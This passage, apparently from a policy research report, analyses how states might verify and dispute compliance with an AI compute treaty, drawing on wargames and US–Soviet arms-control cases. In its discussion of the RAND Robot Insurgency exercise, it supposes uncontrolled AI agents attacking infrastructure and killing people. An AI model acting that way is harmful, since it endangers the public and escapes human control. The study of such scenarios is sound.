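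State A must first decide how much to put in the request. It can name the building and the dates, 1 March to 15 June, but that would reveal to State B almost exactly what the engineer saw. It can ask more vaguely about "unusual activity this year", which protects her but may not persuade two of the three neutral states. Or it can show her statement to the treaty body alone, if it trusts the staff to keep it from State B. The control team should have the neutral states ask at least one awkward question before they vote, such as why State A waited until the run was over.

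Unless State B's government ordered the run itself, it doesn't know whether there was one and has to decide whom to believe. It can take the company's word and tell the council that nothing happened. It can send its own regulator into the building first, which might uncover the truth but might also look like an attempt to remove evidence. It can also offer a tour of one hall and three months of customer bills in place of a full inspection. If State A's players accept, they avoid a confrontation but may miss the evidence. If they refuse, they need a reason that the neutral states will respect.

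The company makes its most important choice during the ten-day wait that follows. Its systems may automatically delete old job records after a set time, and someone has to order them to stop. Otherwise, records will disappear during the wait even if nobody meant to hide anything, and State A will not believe the loss was accidental. The designers at Snezhinsk knew how quickly their evidence would fade, because the substances their inspectors could look for had half-lives ranging from 9 hours to 285 days. For a data center, the control team has to invent the rate at which evidence disappears. It should write down beforehand which traces, such as job logs, saved copies of the model, power bills and customers' own accounts, exist under each version of the truth, and which of them survive for one day, five days and ten.

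Six inspectors have two days in the building. Like the teams at Snezhinsk, they can search widely or follow a suspicion. In a wide search, they would pick chips at random from the 30,000 and check what each was doing between March and June. The run crossed the threshold if it used about 27,000 chips or more for the whole period. If it used only 20,000, a random sample of 20 chips would almost certainly include some that did other work, and the inspectors would soon see that the run was well below the limit. Distinguishing a run on 26,000 chips from one on 28,000 would take a sample of about 300.

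These checks work only if the records are accurate. In the version with the rogue company, the run is recorded as customers' work, so a bigger sample would just produce more false entries. The inspectors would do better to ask a few of the largest customers on the list what they bought. That leaves less time in the halls, requires permission to contact people outside the building, and may involve customers in another country. Informal questions may also help. The players at Snezhinsk concluded that senior officials often know too little to answer in detail, and that casual talk with escorts can yield more.

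Hosts have secrets to protect during an inspection whether or not they have broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host shield sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. State B might keep inspectors out of a hall that serves its armed forces and offer them the hall's power readings instead. The inspectors then have to decide whether the readings are enough, because the hall's 4,000 chips could determine whether a run exceeds the threshold. The host also has to prepare its staff, because people who don't know the treaty well can reveal secrets in conversation that the inspectors weren't looking for.

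On the last evening the inspectors write their report. Both teams at Snezhinsk gave short oral reports, and the evaluators thought a realistic exercise would need a detailed written one. In an AI inspection, writing the report may be the hardest part of the inspectors' job. Suppose they found no sign of a large run but never entered the military hall. They can write that they found no evidence of an undeclared run, or that they found none in the 26,000 chips they could check. Both statements would be true, but State B's team will fight hard for the shorter one. The Chemical Weapons Convention would support the longer one, because it requires the report to assess how much access and cooperation the host gave.

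## From inspection report to political verdict

The inspectors reported no sign of an undeclared run on the 26,000 chips they could check, but State B kept them out of a military hall with 4,000 more. The hall should be a minor concern, because in the 107 days that the engineer described, 4,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 calculations, far below the threshold of 10^26. If the other 26,000 chips really served customers, the building cannot have hosted a violation. It is still uncertain whether the records for those 26,000 chips were true.

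State A's parliament will probably debate the locked hall, and a minister who explains the arithmetic will sound as if he is making excuses for State B. The inspectors only had to say whether they had found evidence of a run. Under the invented figures used earlier, there is still a 10 percent chance that one took place, and the cabinet has to decide what to do about it.

No published exercise has taken an AI dispute as far as a political verdict. In the closest nuclear exercise, from April 2025, participants discussed compliance but apparently made no ruling. The other evidence comes from real disputes over nuclear weapons and from argument.

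### The chance at which a government acts

State A can accuse State B or drop the matter. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real violation. If the chance of a violation is *p*, accusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, and dropping the matter has an expected cost of *p* × M. State A should accuse when dropping the matter would cost more, which is when

*p* > F / (F + M)

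A government that thinks a missed violation is 19 times as bad as a false accusation should act if the chance of a violation is above 5 percent. One that thinks the two are equally bad should wait until the chance is above 50 percent. The table applies these thresholds to the chance of a violation after the alarm (27 percent) and after the clean inspection (10 percent).

| Cost of a missed violation | Threshold | Before the visit (27%) | After the clean report (10%) |
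|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times F | 5% | Accuses | Still accuses |
| 5 times F | 17% | Accuses | Drops the matter |
| Equal to F | 50% | Does not accuse | Does not accuse |

The clean report changes the decision only for governments that put M at roughly three to nine times F. The first government still accuses State B, and the last would not have accused it even without the report. A second, independent clean visit would lower the chance of a violation to about 3 percent, which should stop even the first government from making the accusation. But State B would have to admit inspectors again after a report that it regards as an acquittal.

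Governments also have milder and harsher options than a public accusation, each with its own threshold. For each option, M should include only the harm that option would prevent. Suppose a written question does State A 1 unit of harm if State B is innocent and prevents 10 units if State B is guilty. State A should then ask if the probability of guilt is above 9 percent. If leaving the treaty would do 100 units of harm if State B is innocent and prevent 100 if it is guilty, State A should leave only above 50 percent. At 10 percent, it should keep asking questions and stay in the treaty.

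No published exercise appears to have asked players for these costs. An organiser could have each player write down their estimate of the chance that State B committed a violation, and the lowest chance at which they would publicly accuse it. If two ministers disagree about accusing State B, another visit could help if they disagree about the evidence, but probably not if they disagree about the costs. If a player writes an estimate of 10 percent and a threshold of 5 percent, then votes to drop the case, the organiser should ask what else influenced the vote.

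### Judges who might be inspected next

When a treaty body gives the verdict, every government on its council has its own F and M. The German verification project VeSPoTec ran an exercise close to this situation on 10 and 11 April 2025. Experts from international organisations, think tanks and research institutes simulated the disarmament of three fictional nuclear-armed states under a regional treaty. They first worked out the institutional, technical and legal duties of a Regional Verification Organization, then negotiated measures for each state. In the last phase, the organisers introduced political tension, low trust and technical uncertainty to test the arrangement.

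The players disagreed especially about irreversibility, meaning how to make it hard for a state to rearm. The most sensitive area was the nuclear fuel cycle, where the same plants can supply reactors or bombs. They also discussed how much confidence in a state's compliance would be enough, and how to tell legitimate deterrence from hedging, in which a state keeps the option to rearm. Measuring a state's nuclear material does not reveal its intentions. State A would have the same difficulty if State B spent years training models just below the threshold, because counting State B's chips would not show whether it was running a business or preparing to leave the treaty.

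The players tended to propose limited oversight. VeSPoTec attributes this to every player representing a nuclear-armed state, and suggests that states without nuclear weapons might have pressed for more intrusive measures. This is plausible, but the exercise didn't test it. The players also explored early measures that would interfere little with a state's activities but give that state more to lose by going back on the treaty.

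The published account describes themes from the discussion but mentions no ruling on a particular state's conduct, so it can't show how much confidence would have been enough. It does give organisers of AI exercises a reason to choose the council carefully. A government with large data centers may fear that the standard it applies to State B will later apply to its own sites, which raises its F. The control team could give the three neutral states large data centers in half the sessions and none in the other half, then compare how they judge the same report.

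### Settling the matter without a verdict

Each nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission in which the two governments could question each other. No court or inspectorate judged compliance, so each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) compares three disputes, two of which ended in a settlement.

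The first was about a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, such radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar did neither, but the Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site. They largely agreed that the radar would be no good for guiding interceptors, but they confirmed that its position broke the rule and doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet delegates had to concede this last point in the joint commission. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, six years after the United States first raised the issue in the commission. By then he wanted further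 arms treaties, and US officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be reluctant to approve the next one while the radar stood.

Russia committed a far more significant breach of the 1991 START treaty, which prohibited both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. This let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. A new type was supposed to look different from the old one, and the RS-24 did not, so the commission agreed that Russia would put a red box on its container. Washington had apparently decided not to make an issue of the missile.

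The United States spent six years objecting to a radar with little military value but did not challenge the missile. M clearly included more than military harm. The radar cast doubt on Soviet compliance with other treaties, and accusing the Soviets of a violation also helped the Reagan administration defend its own controversial missile defence programme.

The third dispute ended the INF Treaty in August 2019. The treaty had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised its concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and made them public in 2014, but the treaty's commission did not formally meet to discuss them until late 2016. Washington did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. It had told Russia that it was sure of a violation, and by all indications it had convincing evidence, but it showed this evidence only to some NATO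 allies. Russia denied the allegations and made its own. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, so neither side could request an inspection.

Podvig and Woolf point out that, unlike in the radar case, the two governments never agreed on the basic facts. The Obama administration also seems to have insisted that Russia admit the violation before serious talks. It is hard to say whether a better procedure would have saved the treaty, because Russia had already expressed reservations about the treaty and the Trump administration was sceptical of it too. Podvig and Woolf consider the parties' commitment to arms control more important than any procedure. They chose the three cases as illustrations and left out those in which Moscow raised the concern, so the comparison can't show how often consultation works.

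State A could easily repeat the mistake over the 9M729 by withholding the engineer's account to protect her, which would leave State B with nothing specific to answer. The red box suggests a settlement for the version in which the company passed the threshold by accident. State B could declare the run late, hand over the logs and install a control that stops future runs at 9 × 10^25 calculations. State A would get the information it was entitled to under the treaty, and nobody would have to announce a violation. But other companies might learn that they can exceed the threshold first and declare the run afterwards.

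#### Clarification before an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty encourages this kind of exchange before any inspection. Its Article IV says that states should first make "every effort" to clear up a concern whenever possible, though they keep the right to request an inspection. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, describe three formal routes:

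- A state can question the suspected state directly, which then has 48 hours to answer.
- It can ask the treaty's Director-General for any relevant information that the staff already hold.
- It can ask the Executive Council to obtain an answer, which must arrive within 96 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can ask for more and then request a special council meeting.

The staff circulate the monitoring data, but the states judge compliance themselves. The treaty also does not specify when a state has made "every effort". State B could prolong the exchange with a series of partial answers, and State A could decide that one poor answer was enough.

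Chalmers and Wingo argue that governments can build confidence privately more easily than they can resolve a concern in public. When a state makes a request through the council, all the other parties learn of the request and the response. A government that wants to embarrass a rival may prefer this publicity, and the rival may then refuse to admit even an innocent mistake. Their evidence comes from disputes under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, because the test ban has not entered into force.

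They also discuss a nuclear equivalent of the accidental run. An experiment designed to stay just below the level of a nuclear explosion can briefly exceed it, and declassified US intelligence documents describe such a mishap at a Chinese institute in 1993. The treaty would prohibit such an explosion whatever its size or cause, but other governments might respond to it more mildly than to a deliberate test.

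Players have not really tried clarification either. The letters at Snezhinsk were written in advance, so no player had to draft a convincing answer or decide whether to believe one. An AI exercise could let State A choose whether to ask its question privately or publicly, give State B's team 20 minutes to reply, and record whether State B admits more in private.

### What happens after a finding

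Even if the council finds a violation, State B may have lost nothing by cheating. Fred Iklé, who had worked on this problem at RAND and later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed it in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go further.

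*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the later article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not keep them up if they endangered other policies it cared about. Restoring the old balance would be a weak deterrent, since the violator would gain if it escaped detection and be no worse off if caught. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." To deter cheating, the injured country had to show that it was willing to go beyond restoring the balance and accept the sacrifices involved.

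A calculation with the earlier invented figures shows that State A's willingness to respond matters as much as its ability to detect violations. The alarm and the visit together catch 63 percent of violations. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 100 to State B. If State A responds only by taking that gain away, State B still gains 37 on average and should cheat. State A would need to add a penalty of about 59 to make cheating unprofitable. If State B believes that State A will respond to only half of the violations it detects, and that State B can keep its gain from the rest, the penalty has to rise to about 217.

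The responses available to a government also affect how it reads the evidence. If State A has no response that would do any good, the harm it can prevent is close to zero and its threshold for acting approaches 100 percent. Its ministers may then call the inspectors' report inconclusive when they mean that they don't know what to do about it. Roberts makes a similar observation about American allies, who he thinks must find it more convenient to dispute US evidence than to join in punishing a violator. But he also attributes their doubts about later US claims to Washington's failure in the 1980s to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

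Roberts adds that countries may not enforce a treaty when a violation doesn't threaten them. East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern ones did little about North Korea's. The neutral states on State A and State B's council may likewise accept that State B broke the treaty but see no reason to give up trade with it. These claims rest on argument and history, but an organiser could test part of them by giving every council the same report and telling only half of them that a finding will oblige their own countries to impose sanctions. If the councils told about sanctions find the evidence weaker, the prospect of imposing them is influencing the verdict.

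#### The MIRI draft's answer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, sets out a procedure for such disputes. The accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can have the treaty's technical staff collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage to military force.

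The article on disputes does not specify how many votes a finding requires. If the council needed consensus, as it does for a challenge inspection, State B could veto a finding against itself whenever it had a seat. A separate article lets any party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party need not wait for the council, which reviews the action afterwards, but such actions should be a last resort. MIRI set short deadlines in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling, but concedes that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

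The dispute article also has no step for closing a case after a clean inspection, so State A could raise the same concern again the following week. An organiser who borrows these rules could add a rule that a closed case stays closed for six months unless new evidence appears, and see whether State A's players accept it when they negotiate.

MIRI believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so a government that agrees would set M very high. If it set M at 99 times F, its threshold would be 1 percent. That is below the 2 percent chance of a violation that State A assumed before any alarm, so this government would accuse State B without any evidence. Such a low threshold makes sense for routine questions and inspections, which do little harm if State B is innocent. The threshold for an attack would be much higher, because F would then include the risk of starting a war with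 an innocent state.

### When a better monitor makes agreement harder

Better monitoring could help if State A is still unsure after a clean inspection, but Daley (2026) warns that it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, makes this argument in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that recalls the dispute over three or seven inspections. The article uses an example very close to the running case, in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance.

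He argues that several familiar problems make one another worse. A monitor that is good at spotting undeclared runs is also good at uncovering other information. A series of harmless compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. The other state can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. The monitored state therefore limits what it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty point to this doubt and call for a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which exposes more secrets.

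Daley illustrates the political step with the nuclear test ban. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work, because that depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of the ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable.

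The values used earlier for the negotiation show that a better monitor can prevent a treaty. State A is ahead in AI and values a treaty that State B keeps at 100 and no treaty at 90. With a basic monitor, there is an 8 percent chance that State B cheats undetected, and State A exposes secrets worth 1. The treaty is then worth 91, so State A signs. A better monitor reduces the chance of undetected cheating to 3 percent but exposes secrets worth 8. The treaty is then worth 89, so State A refuses. If engineers could limit the loss of secrets to 3, the treaty would be worth 94, more than with the basic monitor. Daley's warning therefore applies only when the extra secrets a new monitor exposes are worth more than the assurance it adds.

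Daley proposes designing for what he calls filterability. The monitor should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He expects his measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

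The historical record supports Daley only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union first monitored each other mainly with satellites and other remote sensors, and later accepted data exchanges and on-site inspections. If the cycle were inevitable, greater access should have led to ever greater demands, yet the INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. However, relations had improved before the two sides accepted intrusive inspections, so this may reflect politics more than monitoring. In Daley's cycle, the monitored state is the one protecting secrets, but in the 9M729 dispute the accuser also withheld its evidence.

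Exercises have covered only the beginning of the cycle. The VeSPoTec players, who all represented states that would face inspection, preferred limited oversight. In the student negotiation, the US delegation followed its instructions and asked for access that it could not easily grant in return. Neither exercise appears to have included a second round of the dispute with an improved monitor.

An organiser could do this in two rounds. In the first, State A receives a clean report based on a basic monitor, and its players write down what further access they would need to drop the case. The control team then grants that access, gives State B a list of what the new monitor will reveal, and starts a second dispute that also ends in a clean report. A legislature should question State A's ministers in both rounds, because Daley's cycle depends on domestic opponents. If he is right, State B will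 try to withdraw some of the access, and State A will ask for more access than it did in the first round, even though it has less reason to doubt the report. A second group should play both rounds with the basic monitor, to show whether State A's players ask for more simply because it is their second dispute.

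## How teams respond when the evidence stays unclear

State A's cabinet still puts the chance of an undeclared run at 10 percent, and State B considers the matter closed. State A could accept the uncertainty, question State B again in private, accuse it in public, leave the treaty, start a large training run of its own, sabotage State B's data centers, or attack them.

The best evidence on these choices comes from two sets of exercises that did not begin with a suspected treaty violation. In Intelligence Rising, teams race to build advanced AI, and in RAND's Robot Insurgency, a US committee faces a cyberattack of unknown origin. A government may well be quicker to use force against a rival that is about to overtake it, or that seems to have attacked it, than against one that may have failed to declare a training run.

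### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

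Each turn represents two years. A team may take two policy actions, which its players can invent, and it divides its research effort among projects on a chart that shows which advances in AI depend on others. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have chosen. They can keep a move secret, in which case the facilitator works out the result in private. The facilitator decides what happens by comparing the teams' scores for military strength, cyber capability, influence and money, and often rolls dice as well.

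The chart ends with what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reach it on the same final turn. Each team then rolls to see whether its system is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

These rules suit a story that covers many years. A dispute like State A's would begin and end within a single turn, and a government that demanded an inspection would use half of its policy actions for two years. That may be one reason players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, though the facilitators do not give this explanation.

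The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to design the game. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly use phrases such as "quite a few games" to describe how often something happened. The findings show what players sometimes do, but not how likely they are to do it.

### Treaties that somebody broke

A few games included an agreement to slow down the most advanced AI or to develop it jointly. The facilitator could then run a defection check by asking each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. Even so, at least one team with large research resources usually tried. As an example of deception in general, the facilitators describe Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is finished,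 then continuing in secret.

"Usually at least one" may make cheating sound more common than it is. If each of four parties independently cheated in 20 percent of games, an invented figure, at least one would cheat in 59 percent of games. With only two parties, the figure would be 36 percent. The facilitators give no counts, so the true rate for a single team could be much higher or lower than 20 percent.

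Timing probably made cheating more attractive too. Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, and players broke many of the resulting hasty agreements within minutes. A team that cheats on the last turn loses no future benefit from the treaty and has little time left to face consequences, whereas State A and State B expect to deal with each other for years.

Some of the broken agreements ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. These are the only cases in either set of exercises in which players fought after a breach of an AI treaty. Unlike in the running case, verification affected only how hard it was to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no team inspecting another, weighing unclear evidence or listening to an accused state's explanation. They also do not explain how the other teams found out about a defection, and they mention no game in which a team accused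 an innocent one. Their account is therefore some evidence that real cheating can lead to violence, but it provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

The facilitators nevertheless came to believe that the best chance of a good ending comes from building trust over years and then agreeing to treaties with rigorous verification. Few of their games reached that point, so they were judging mainly from what the other games lacked.

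### Three culprits and three responses

Robot Insurgency begins with an attack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world.

In every run, the players discussed who the most likely culprit was, and their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they thought the United States and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks before it spread. The players saw that these responses were incompatible, because the government could hardly mobilise against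 China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

The second turn revealed that uncontrolled AI agents were the culprit. A government that had threatened China a week earlier would then have needed its help. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response, or whether any group ended the first turn by recommending mobilisation. Players saw the danger of blaming the wrong culprit, but the exercise does not show how often they would have made that mistake.

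Players leaned towards acting despite the unclear evidence because they feared another attack. They said that not knowing what might come in the next few days would incline them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also looked for what they called no-regret responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

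State A's cabinet has a similar problem, because "State B broke the treaty" could mean an accident, a rogue company or a deliberate breach by the government. If these are equally likely, the 10 percent chance of a violation includes only about a 3 percent chance that State B's government ordered the run. Sanctions meant to punish that government would fit only this last case. If a rogue company was to blame, State A would do better to help State B's regulator investigate, since a public accusation might lead the regulator to defend the company. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a quick way to tell an accident from an intentional attack for much the same reason.

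No-regret steps, which are useful under any explanation, are harder to find in a treaty dispute. State A can ask for records to be preserved and order more satellite images, but defensive measures are riskier. If State A moves its own chips into more secure buildings and admits fewer visitors, State B may reasonably suspect that State A is preparing a hidden run.

The evidence here on attacks of unknown origin comes only from Robot Insurgency. RAND's series includes another scenario, Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed among the subjects of future after-action reports.

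### From a private question to a strike

The table sorts the six responses by what provoked them. The first two columns draw on Intelligence Rising and the last on Robot Insurgency, where players could only recommend actions. A dash means the published account describes no example.

| Response | Breach of an AI treaty | Rival's lead or conduct in a race | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask privately | – | – | Players wanted a channel to China |
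| Accuse publicly | – | Yes, in most games | Players wanted to identify the culprit first |
| Leave the treaty | – | – | No treaty in the scenario |
| Restart one's own programme | – | Yes, as part of the race | Some players wanted new defensive AI |
| Sabotage | Yes, after a real breach | Yes, widespread | Players wanted to counterattack the AI agents |
| Strike | Yes, after a real breach | Yes, in some games | Players considered force if China was to blame |

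The first column has entries only for the two most violent responses, but this does not show that governments would skip the milder ones. The defection check was secret, and the facilitators recorded the conflict that followed because it changed the ending. A team could easily have complained to another across the table without anyone writing it down.

#### Asking in private

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI to be in place before a crisis. They asked for it in the second turn, when they already knew that AI agents were responsible. State A, by contrast, would use such a channel to question the government it suspects, which might treat the question as a warning and hide something.

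Lack of time could also rule out this response. Shamir and colleagues found in their exercises with European officials that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, even though the risks crossed borders. They call for arrangements that governments can activate quickly. In the running case, that would mean choosing in advance which officials exchange questions and how soon they must answer. State A is under less pressure than those European officials were, because the suspected run is already over. But if it believes State B is about to release the resulting model, it may lose patience just as quickly.

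#### Accusing in public

In most games of Intelligence Rising, teams used underhand methods in secret while publicly presenting themselves as honest and denouncing other teams' unethical behaviour. A team could apparently accuse another of something it was doing itself, so a neutral state should not take State A's indignation as evidence that State B is guilty.

The committee in Robot Insurgency had a stronger reason to hold back, because players wanted to know who owned or had launched the AI agents before they tried to rally other countries against a culprit. Two of the four groups also worried about the public at home. They agreed the government would need a clear message but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

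State A would face less panic over an undeclared training run, but an accusation would still be hard to withdraw. A minister who has told parliament that State B cheated will find it awkward to accept an innocent explanation two weeks later. None of the players had to face the consequences of a false public accusation.

#### Leaving the treaty

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe teams that cheated on agreements, but no team that announced its withdrawal because it thought another had cheated. Elections were the more visible threat to agreements in their games. Every two turns, the facilitator rolled dice to choose the US president's party, taking account of conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, the new administration often abandoned the previous strategy, and other teams could no longer rely on US promises.

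This finding depends heavily on who played the roles. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, and portrayals of a new Republican president varied widely. The exercises support the conclusion that players expected a change of government to endanger a treaty, but they don't establish that it would.

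The finding suggests that State A could tolerate a 10 percent doubt in March and leave the treaty over the same doubt in November. An organiser could test this by holding an election between the inspectors' report and the cabinet's decision, then giving the new ministers the same file.

#### Restarting one's own programme

A government that doubts its rival may decide to train a large model as insurance. No team in Intelligence Rising is described as restarting a paused programme for this reason, but players rarely needed a reason like this to build. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Teams gathered researchers, data and chips, and companies close to the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to make governments pay for it.

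In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew about AI risks and had discussed them during the game. Some groups did agree to pause earlier, before any team was close to deployment, and their games often ended better. This suggests that a pause is easier to start than to maintain once a team is close to deployment, but the groups that paused early may have been more cautious from the beginning.

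In each run of Robot Insurgency, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during an attack by uncontrolled AI, so that the United States could quickly produce AI for cyber defence. State A's ministers could similarly argue that they need a powerful model to protect the country from whatever State B has secretly trained. If they trained it without declaring it, State A would breach the treaty in response to a violation that State B might not have committed.

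Several things slowed development in Intelligence Rising. When a government took over its AI companies or partnered with them, cooperation became easier, although companies in an American partnership often kept the final say over deployment. Disruptions to the chip supply also delayed progress but did not stop it, and they increased mistrust.

#### Spying and sabotage

Teams used cyber operations early and often. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and states also bribed employees of foreign companies. Later in a game, a bloc that was ahead in cyber capability but behind in AI could steal the leader's work and suddenly change who was winning.

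Hacking a suspect's data center appeals to a state that still can't tell whether a violation occurred, because it might reveal the truth without a council vote or ten days' notice. But an intrusion to copy files can also be the first step toward destroying them. The facilitators give the example of a joint operation by China and Tencent that could either halt Alphabet's most advanced project or steal its results. If State B discovers State A in its network, it can't be sure whether State A intended to copy files or destroy them.

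Players may have found sabotage easier to justify than open force because it seemed to break fewer norms. They could also prepare for it in secret. The facilitators thought a build-up of cyber capability was often more destabilising than one of military strength, possibly because rivals could see a military build-up coming. Better defences offered some protection, and companies and governments sometimes combined theirs when they expected an attack, but a lucky roll could still defeat them.

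Robot Insurgency describes a different kind of sabotage. Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to strike back at them. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, but they were unsure how to do any of this well. The agents were an active danger that no government claimed to control, so the players' willingness to attack them is weak evidence for what they would do to a foreign company's computers over a missing declaration.

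#### Using force

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the bloc that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. Some attacks were cyber operations and others were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers, led to the loss of safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their systems in a hurry.

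The losing side launched these attacks because it feared that the winner would dominate it permanently, or that the winner was neglecting safety and might endanger everyone. Either fear can arise without a treaty or a breach. These players would have feared an honest State B a month from overtaking State A more than a dishonest one five years behind.

Teams also used force to gain resources, which is different from reacting to ambiguous evidence. In around a third of the most recent games, China's need for chips was the main reason for its actions towards Taiwan, and it invaded to take control of the island's chip factories. Most participants came from Europe and North America, so this is a Western guess at how Beijing would behave.

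Military force rarely decided anything before the last part of a game. The facilitators believe that a prior agreement could make the final attack less likely if it guaranteed that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their independence whoever finished first. They admit that this guarantee would be hard to enforce, because a state that gains overwhelming power could break it. Better monitoring can't provide that assurance. State A may attack because it fears what State B will do with a model, and an accurate count of State B's chips could make that fear worse.

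In Robot Insurgency, doubt about who was responsible made players less willing to use force, at least while they saw several plausible explanations. Worry about further attacks had the opposite effect. State A has no comparable reason to hurry over an undeclared run that ended months ago, unless someone in the cabinet argues that a second run is already under way.

### Separating suspicion from fear of falling behind

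Since the strongest reactions came from teams that feared a rival's lead, an organiser who wants to study treaty disputes should vary the gap between the states separately from the evidence. Half the sessions could include the alarm and the unsatisfying clean report, and the other half routine monitoring with no alarm. Within each half, State B could be a year behind State A in some sessions and about to overtake it in the others. That makes four versions, or 12 sessions if each runs three times.

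Before any discussion, every State A player would privately choose one of the six responses and explain the choice. If players choose sabotage mainly when State B is about to overtake them, and the alarm makes little difference, the treaty dispute is more of a pretext than a cause. If the alarm matters even when State B is far behind, suspicion is causing the response. With three sessions of each version, only a large difference would be convincing.

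Each turn should also cover a few days of scenario time instead of two years, and players should not know which turn is the last, so that nobody cheats or attacks expecting no response. State B should have its own team.

Finally, each response should take a realistic amount of time. The control team might rule that State B must answer a private question within two days, that a cyber operation takes a week to prepare, and that a military strike takes three weeks. State A could start several responses at once and cancel any of them before it happened. The note-taker should record whether the cabinet reads State B's answer before the operation begins, and whether it cancels the operation if the answer is good.

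## Judging what the results are worth

Suppose an organiser plays the dispute between State A and State B four times, and State A never leaves the treaty. Four sessions can't establish that governments will stay in an AI treaty even when they still suspect a violation, though even one session can establish several weaker claims.

### What one session can settle

A single session can show that a way of cheating is possible. If a team playing State B deletes its logs while waiting for the inspectors, and nobody suggested it, treaty negotiators should plan for a real government having the same idea. But if the deletion goes unnoticed only because of a facilitator's die roll, the session isn't evidence that it would work.

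A single session can also reveal a question that nobody in the room can answer, or a rule that is unclear. The players in Two Moonshots could not tell whether a company had built AGI. The specialists at Snezhinsk discovered in one exercise that they did not know when the test-ban treaty's 12 flying hours begin to count. More exercises would have added little, because the gap is in the treaty's text. Who plays also matters less, since a rule that confuses specialists will probably confuse ministers too.

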